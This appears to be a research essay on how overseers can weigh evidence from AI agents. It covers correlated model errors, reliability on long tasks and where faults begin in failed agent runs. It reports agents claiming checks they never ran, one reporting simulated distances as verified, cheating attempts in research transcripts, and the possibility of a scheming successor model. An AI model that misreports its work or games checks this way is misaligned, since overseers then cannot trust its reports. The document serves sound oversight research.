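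Such a test will not always favour the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a murder suspect has the same blood type as a stain at the scene and a witness reports seeing the suspect nearby. This evidence would raise the probability of guilt from 0.01 to about 0.22, or from 0.1 to about 0.76. It is too weak to settle a disagreement about the starting probability, and a network can only show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

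An overseer is better placed than a judge to know how often a source reports things that are not there. Researchers can plant faults in a database, as Kwok and colleagues did, and count an agent's false reports. But those rates may not apply to an unfamiliar system.

If the numbers seem too speculative, an analyst can leave them out. Hampson and van Leeuwen (2026) study networks with only the claims and arrows. From such a network, the analyst can still see that two steps depend on the same clock, but not how much that matters.

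### Missing arrows and missing explanations

Different analysts can draw different networks for the same case, and no established method determines which is right. The arrow from the clock to the search hardly matters in the damaged-records network, because the answer is about 0.62 with or without it. Omitting an explanation can matter much more. Suppose the previous version of the software contained the same fault and had damaged the records before the update ran. The new version would then damage the copy too, although it had not caused the original damage. If this possibility raised the probability of a damaged copy from 0.02 to 0.2 when the update was not the cause, then after a test that damaged the copy, the probability that the update was the cause would be 0.88 instead of 0.99. Withdrawing the update would also restore the version that did the damage.

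Relevant evidence can seem irrelevant when a comparison leaves out an explanation, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fred and Bill rob a man, who is struck on the head and dies. Evidence that he had a heart attack six months earlier is equally probable whichever of them struck him, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it seems irrelevant. But it makes both accounts less likely, because the man may not have died from the blow.

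The choice of hypotheses also caused problems in the case of Barry George, whom a British jury convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Investigators had found a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. An expert later put the probability of this finding at 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer, which made the particle worthless as evidence, and George won his appeal in 2007. Fenton and colleagues found from the transcript that the expert had switched between pairs of hypotheses, so the ratio of the two probabilities had no clear meaning.

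Bayesian networks can help with this problem by representing each hypothesis separately. De Zoete and colleagues used them to examine several supposed paradoxes of legal proof. They argue that the paradoxes come from combining separate hypotheses into one and separate pieces of evidence into one, and disappear once the network represents each hypothesis and piece of evidence separately.

An analyst can also reserve some probability for causes that nobody has thought of. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) consider a judge who gives each of three possible explanations of an event a probability below 0.5, and so cannot find any of them more likely than not. If an overseer added "something else" to an agent's list of explanations, the probability of the agent's preferred one would sometimes fall below 0.5 too. The probability of "something else" is hard to update, because nobody can say how likely a log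 entry would be under an undescribed cause.

### What a network cannot easily express

Even with good numbers and a complete list of explanations, a network may be unable to represent some of the reasoning. Di Bello's *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* separates two kinds of inference that criminal cases combine. Event-level inferences show why certain actions amount to a crime, and identity-level inferences connect the defendant to those actions. Each can strengthen the other, and Di Bello argues that this interaction is hard to represent in ordinary networks.

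Each claim in an ordinary network is a complete statement, such as "the update caused the damage". The network cannot directly represent the claim "whichever program wrote to the table at 14:05 caused the damage" while leaving open which program that was. But investigators often establish what happened before they know who or what did it. Evidence about the program's behaviour may then help them identify it, and evidence about its identity may explain why it behaved that way.

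Di Bello concludes that networks need a richer language, one that can refer to people and things as well as to whole statements. Analysts can sometimes manage without one. Kadane and Schum handled Wade's testimony by adding a separate claim that someone who looked like Sacco was at the scene. For the damaged records, an analyst could replace the true-or-false conclusion with a list of possible causes: the update, a script, a failing disk, or something else. This is practical with four candidates, but much harder when an agent investigates thousands of programs that might each have made several of the changes.

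A probable account of events also does not settle how to judge them. In *Building a Stronger Case*, van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues observe that existing networks do not interpret a scenario in legal terms, and they propose adding the law to the network. An overseer who accepts that the update caused the damage would still need to decide whether the company's rules call for withdrawing the update.

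## Evidence that shares a source of error

The test on an intact copy nearly settled the case of the damaged records because it did not depend on the evidence behind the agent's first argument. A test that relied on that evidence would have been much weaker evidence, even if it gave the same result.

### Agreement and dependence

Two sources have dependent errors when learning that one is wrong changes the probability that the other is wrong. Two agents that are each right 95% of the time will give the same answer to about 90% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. Someone has to look at the questions the agents get wrong to find out whether their errors are dependent.

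Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Then:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two agents check the same 1,000 false claims and each wrongly accepts 100. If their errors are independent, they will both accept about 10 of the claims, so the second agent catches about 90 of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will both accept about 37, and the second agent catches only about 63.

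An overseer usually cannot use this formula, because it requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that does not require this knowledge. The overseer asks both agents about a claim and its opposite, such as "the update ran before the damage began" and "the update did not run before the damage began". If both agents accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses the shared error because their answers are consistent.

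### A copy built from the same logs

Before any test, the probability that the update caused the damage is about 0.63, or odds of 1.7 to 1. The earlier calculation gave a test on an intact copy a likelihood ratio of 45. A more cautious overseer might put the probability that the copy will be damaged in the test at 0.9 if the update caused the original damage and 0.09 if it did not, since an older fault could have the same effect. The likelihood ratio is then 10. If the copy suffers the same damage, the odds rise to 17 to 1 and the probability to about 0.94.

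Now suppose nobody had saved a copy, so the agent rebuilt the table by using the log to undo every change since the update began. If the log times are wrong or an entry is missing, the rebuilt table may already contain the damage, in which case the test will end with a damaged table whatever the update does. Faulty logs are also one of the main reasons the agent might have wrongly blamed the update in the first place. If the logs are misleading in 40% of the cases where the update is not to blame, the probability of a damaged copy in those cases rises from 0.09 to about 0.45. The ratio falls to 2, and the probability that the update was the cause reaches only about 0.77.

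For either test, an agent could write that it ran the update on a copy and reproduced the damage, so the overseer has to ask where the copy came from.

### Ten studies and one assumption

The same problem can be much larger with more evidence. Suppose ten studies each support a claim with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 98%.

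But suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten will support the claim whether or not the claim is true. The chance of ten favourable results is then at least 10% even if the claim is false. If the claim is true, that chance is at most 100%, so the ratio for all ten together is at most 1/0.1, or 10. The claim that started at 1 in 1,000 would end at no more than about 1%.

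Checking the assumption can raise this limit, but an eleventh study of the same kind cannot. If a check reduces the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the limit rises from 10 to 100.

The combined ratio may also be well below the limit. Suppose that when the assumption holds, each study has a 0.9 chance of supporting a true claim and a 0.3 chance of supporting a false one. The following table shows the combined ratio when every study supports the claim.

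| Number of studies | Ratio if the assumption is certain | Ratio if it has a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 2.1 |

The ratio in the last column falls after the fourth study. Even if the claim is true, a sound study fails to support it one time in ten, so a long run of favourable results starts to suggest the assumption is false.

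Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They used experimental data in which about half of witnesses picked out a guilty suspect and about 13% picked out an innocent one, and assumed that 1% of parades are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict.

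These limits depend on what happens when the shared assumption fails. If a false assumption made the ten studies give random results, some would contradict the others and the overseer would have a warning.

### How sound research can mislead in sum

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to research that AI agents produce. The paper considers a plan in which agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

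Some of the research may contain errors that nobody notices. But the estimate could be wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, an agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor is safe. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave. Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation:

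- **Agents:** They share weights, training data and training methods, so they may share biases too.
- **Human reviewers:** They tend to have the same blind spots as one another.
- **The research process:** Different papers use the same assumptions, methods and concepts.

Human research has the second and third problems as well. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a medium for light waves, the luminiferous aether, without good evidence for it. They give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse:

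1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
2. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
3. Shared weights and training add correlation that human research does not have.
4. Agents can produce far more research, which leaves more room for hidden connections between papers.
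5. Agents may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

The third and fourth reasons concern dependence directly, and the others explain why a shared error might survive review. In most fields, later experiments would expose the error, but here a mistaken estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before that happens.

An overseer could avoid some of the difficulty by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Comparing papers two at a time is not enough either, because a group can be dependent even when no pair is. Suppose three agents answer four questions. All three get the first question wrong, and each gets a different one of the remaining three wrong. Each agent is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together on one question in four, as independence would predict. But all three are also wrong together on one question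 in four, when independence would predict one in eight.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for overseeing advanced AI, including debate between AI systems, do not handle this problem well. One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly.

### Whether AI errors are more correlated than human errors

There is good evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

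Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. With *k* judges and an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

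Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question. This comparison favours people, because the study counted whatever most of 100 human annotators chose as the correct answer, even if most of them had made the same mistake. In a second comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Differences between the questions used in these studies may explain part of the gap.

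There is good evidence that AI errors are correlated. It is plausible, but less certain, that they are more correlated than human errors. None of these studies examined research papers, which take many more decisions to produce than short answers.

Some evidence about AI research is more encouraging. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude could test its ideas on some benchmarks but never saw others. Its best methods also worked on the unseen benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had used. If Claude had only exploited flaws in the benchmarks it could see, its methods would probably have failed on the others, unless those had the same flaws.

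AI research can also become uniform. In the project's work on sycophancy, 98% of the methods Claude proposed used the same published technique. Claude Opus 4.8 searched about 1,600 transcripts of the work for cheating and found attempts in 2.4% of them, but a Claude model might miss the same things as the Claude agents it was checking. Anthropic acknowledges that benchmarks are only proxies for real behaviour and that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure.

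A distinction in Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating this kind of research helps explain the different conclusions. Carlsmith expects people to be able to evaluate empirical safety research fairly well, because it resembles ordinary science, where they have a good record. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can do little to check it except think about it. Anthropic's project was empirical and had a score for every attempt. Bowkis and colleagues are mostly concerned with the later judgement about what many such scores imply for a system that nobody can safely test.

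### What repeated runs have in common

The easiest way to get a second opinion from an agent is to run it again. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has run 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, usually several times each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of these sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

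The 60% figure assumes that a system's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a person. But two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. If a system always solves one and never solves the other, its runs on each task will all agree, even though no run affects another. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, treats runs as independent after accounting for each task's difficulty. On that assumption, the extra unanimity shows how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

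*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a coding agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each. The agent succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28, so all eight attempts had the same outcome on 70% of the tasks. Overall, 68% of its attempts succeeded. If its chance of success had been 68% on every task, all eight attempts would have had the same outcome on only about 7 of the 150 tasks.

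Chance affects the results of some agents more than others. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) includes a pilot analysis of two older Llama models that attempted 522 software problems at least four times each. In that analysis, the difficulty of the problem accounted for 53% of the variation in results, and differences between runs accounted for 42%. Running an agent again can fix a failure caused by bad luck but rarely helps when the problem is too hard for it. In the paper's data on seven newer models, 45% of failures were on problems that none of the seven solved.

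An overseer can see whether the runs' answers match, but not whether any of them are correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement indicates correctness by analysing 50 answers from the same model to each of many difficult questions. Agreement was only weakly correlated with correctness. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller model that wrote out its reasoning was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. Each question had only four options, so wrong answers were more likely to match than they would be in an open investigation.

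### Voting among runs and models

A majority vote removes errors that vary from run to run but keeps those that most runs share. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on 70% of its tasks, and 20% of the time on the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is 69%. The following table compares it with an agent that has a 69% chance of being right on each task. Each answer is either right or wrong.

| Runs in the vote | Accuracy if every task is equally hard | Accuracy if 30% of tasks are much harder |
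|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 77% | 71% |
| 9 | 89% | 71% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 70% |

With many runs, the vote is right on nearly all the easier tasks and wrong on nearly all the harder ones. In general, the failure rate approaches the share of tasks on which a single run is wrong more than half the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that voting can fail less often than this when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win without a majority.

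Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

If every model is wrong, no way of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. That is only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it was about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. (The example of the four questions shows how this can happen.)

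Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce how often they accept the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, in the formula, how often two models are wrong together depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a more different one.

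A split vote is still a good reason to investigate further. In Kohli's study, the panel was right on 90.9% of the questions where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous questions, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

If the overseer in the damaged-records case ran the agent repeatedly on the same logs, the agent might blame the update every time. Suppose, as before, that the logs are misleading in 40% of the cases where the update is not to blame, and that the agent would then make the same mistake in every run. The extra runs could multiply the odds that the update is to blame by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, which would raise the probability from 0.63 to about 0.81. A single test on a copy saved before the update would raise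 it to 0.94.

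## How often long AI runs go wrong, and where

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. This is the product rule applied to equal steps: 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is just under 0.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*, when the chance of getting each step right is *p*:

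steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

(Here ln is the natural logarithm.) Once *p* is high, small improvements make a large difference:

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at which success falls below 50% | Longest task with at least a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | None |
| 99% | 69 | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 100 steps |

The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that the chance of a mistake stays the same whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It also counts only links, the steps the task requires. Real runs depart from all of these assumptions, in ways that sometimes help the agent and sometimes hurt it.

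### Measuring tasks by human time

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It has AI systems attempt many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the results, and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time, called the system's 50% time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons are measured by how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish the same task much faster.

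The exact figures depend on uncertain estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. In its task set of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another in how long they take, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

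A bigger problem for an overseer is that these horizons apply to tasks whose answers software can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even among AI code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests, software maintainers would reject about half, according to a March 2026 finding included in METR's *Notes*.

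Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that the extrapolated horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are rough, because they are one commentator's reconstructions and the companies give their agents different work from METR's. Still, it would be unwise to apply METR's horizons directly to an investigation like that of the damaged records, where no test confirms the answer when the agent delivers it.

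The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Whether the risk of failure falls as a run goes on

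The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails at a given point, given that it has not failed before. It is constant in the simple model, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it is also roughly constant for real agents when time is measured as the minutes a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

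A constant hazard rate fitted METR's early data fairly well. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply completing about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

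Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing how a more flexible curve fitted METR's data:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50% horizon, and *k* describes how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, and most were near 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

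If the hazard rate fell within each run, an overseer could trust an agent more the longer it had worked without failing. But METR's curve compares different tasks, so the hazard rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, with a 1% chance of failing at each step, and 100 hard ones, with a 10% chance. At the first step, it fails 5.5% of them. After 50 steps, about 60 easy tasks and perhaps one hard task are still going, so it fails only about 1.1% of the remaining tasks at the next step. The average hazard rate has fallen by four fifths because nearly all the hard tasks have already failed.

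Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao worked out how widely it applies. If an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the type of curve METR fits is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Estimating the curve more precisely would not show which of these is happening.

Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate. For many of the most capable models, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer of METR's two data sets, however, the sign of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. This can't be confirmed from METR's data, because no task appears in them at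 two lengths.

### Why a 50% horizon says little about 99% reliability

The shape of the curve matters most when an overseer needs an agent to be right nearly every time. The table below applies three curves to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last curve is the type METR fits, with a slope that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
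|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling hazard rate (*k* = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's type of curve | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The three curves agree exactly at 27 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 17. Ord reports a similar gap between curves fitted to real results. The 99% horizon from the falling-hazard curve was one twentieth of that from METR's curve, although the two curves fitted the data about equally well.

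Testing could settle the matter, but it would take many tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. A tester would therefore need about 300 successes in a row, on different tasks of similar length, to be reasonably confident that an agent is at least 99% reliable. METR's January 2026 task set had only 228 tasks, of all lengths. Repeating a few tasks many times would not be enough, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

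An overseer who knows only that an agent has a 27-hour horizon can't tell whether to rely on it for a half-hour task.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao also tested directly whether the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. The tasks were chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The prompt gave a starting number, a list of numbers to multiply by, and a list of numbers to add. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare performance on identical steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at both lengths, reasoning before it answered.

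In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had only those steps, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In two further experiments with new chains, the drops were between 9.5 and 14 points. In a fourth, another model did chains of 48 and 96 steps, and the drop on the first 48 was 31.5 points. Zhao registered the plans for all four experiments in advance.

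Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, and little came from the request for more answers. This is surprising because the longer lists added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second model, the longer lists explained about half of the drop.

The extra mistakes were also unevenly spread. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Applying the product rule to the model's error rate on short tasks would have greatly underestimated how often it failed on long ones.

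Zhao then gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate returned to about what it had been on a short task. This suggests that an overseer can make a long run more reliable by splitting it into parts and checking the result that passes from one part to the next. The check is essential because a wrong result would spoil everything after it. Checking is much harder for an investigation than for arithmetic, since an investigation may have no intermediate result that anyone can verify.

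### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found a different reason why errors build up. They gave models a list of many common words, each with a number. On every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The models answered without reasoning first. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

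To find out why, the researchers altered each model's record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect when the record was correct, but they also got worse as errors increased. One likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors.

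The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards these models for succeeding at the task over continuing the text in a likely way. Another possible reason is that the models did not refer to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new turn.

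A model can ignore its earlier mistakes without correcting them, though. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to the total it already had, so a model could make one early mistake, get every later turn right, and still finish with the wrong total. Likewise, an agent that misread the clock in the damaged-records case could reason well for the rest of the run and still blame the wrong program.

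Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If all the additions were equally hard, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

Agents seem more likely to repair their own mistakes when something shows them that they have made one. Sinha and colleagues told models without built-in reasoning to check their answers on every turn, but this did not fully solve the problem. The copies of Claude that translated Bun were in a better position because failed tests showed that the code was still wrong, and they could keep working until the tests passed.

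METR's time horizons do not show how many of their own mistakes agents fix. If each minute of human work counts as one step, an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks makes about one fatal mistake per 2,300 steps. It could reach that rate by making very few mistakes, or by making many and fixing most of them. The second kind of agent is riskier for an overseer when an investigation has no tests, because the agent may depend on feedback it will not get there.

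### Where faults enter in failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied where errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions that involved searching the web or running code. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, the point at which the failure became visible, and any evidence against the error that appeared in between.

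No person has annotated the same runs in the same way, so nobody knows how often Claude was wrong. The one partial check uses 88 of the runs, in which people had already marked the step with the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs, and later in only 11 of them. It often chose an earlier step, usually because the plan or an early list of facts already contained the error that the agents later acted on.

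In these 88 runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. *Failure as a Process*, which Wang and colleagues cite, also describes early errors and much later symptoms in 1,794 runs by coding agents.

The most common fault, in 42% of the 95 runs, was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent claimed something it had not observed, such as the result of a check it never ran. In 10 runs, all by the same system, a managing agent passed on a garbled or altered version of the task, so the other agents never saw the original.

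The early median does not mean the hazard rate falls during a run. Many runs were short. In the larger of the two main groups, the median length was 9 steps, so the 18% point falls in the second step. When agents fail often, the first fatal mistake also tends to come early. In the simple model, an agent with a 3% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 steps would fail about 95% of the time, and half of its failed runs would go wrong by about step 22.

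In 72% of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

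In 31% of these runs, an agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had misled them, so the same problem came back in another form.

All of these runs failed, so the sample leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a mistake and fixed it. It can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, or how worried an overseer should be to find an example. The level of worry depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such examples are in failed runs than in successful ones. In about 63% of the failed runs, agents saw contrary evidence and didn't act on it. Finding an example would multiply the odds of failure by about 6 if 10% of successful runs contained something that looked similar, but by only about 1.3 if 50% did.

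### Where an overseer should look

An overseer who cannot read a whole trajectory should probably start with the agent's understanding of the task, its plan, and the first facts it recorded. An error there can affect everything that follows, and a mistake that stands out near the end may only be a consequence of it. In the damaged-records case, the agent would have decided early in the run to trust the log times, and that decision determined which hour it searched. Reading only the opening would not be enough, though, since half of the faults Claude identified entered after the first 18% of the run.

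The next step is to search the rest of the trajectory for anything that contradicts the early claims the conclusion depends on. For example, the agent might have opened a backup report whose times differed from the server's by an hour, noted the difference, and moved on. By Claude's assessment, an independent judge reading the evidence that the agents did not use could have caught 74% of the failures, more than any other safeguard Wang and colleagues considered. The researchers did not rerun the tasks with such a judge.

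If an agent changed course after a warning, the overseer should check whether it also gave up the claim that the warning cast doubt on. Claude judged that restarting the agent from an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restarted agent would have repeated it.

It is also worth checking that an agent wrote the final answer. In a separate search of 58 failed runs by one system, Wang and colleagues found 25 in which the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An overseer who read only those answers would have seen no sign that the investigation was unfinished.

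## Scoring and checking each step of AI reasoning

An overseer who cannot read a whole trajectory may want software to read it and mark the doubtful steps. Researchers have trained models to do this, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. The task is hard because a step can go wrong in several ways.

### Three faults in one short calculation

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, illustrate the main faults with a problem that states x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model solves it as follows:

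1. It copies the fraction as 3/5, which misstates the source.
2. From x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 it derives 5x = 9x − 20. This does not follow, because the last number should be 21.
3. From 5x = 9x − 20 it derives x = 5. The algebra is valid, but the result inherits the earlier errors. (The right answer is 14.)

Each fault needs a different check. Someone can find the first by looking at the source and the second by redoing one line of algebra, but they can't find the third by reading only the last two lines. The third is also the least useful to report on its own, because the overseer needs to know where the error began.

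In the damaged-records case, the agent might misread 14:05 in the log as 13:05, infer that the update wrote to the table merely because its code could, or reason correctly from a wrong clock that the update came first. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most research on checking steps concerns formal reasoning, where logic is the main worry. A system that looks things up also needs a check that each step matches what it found. In about a quarter of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault was a claim about something the agent had not observed.

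### Models that score steps

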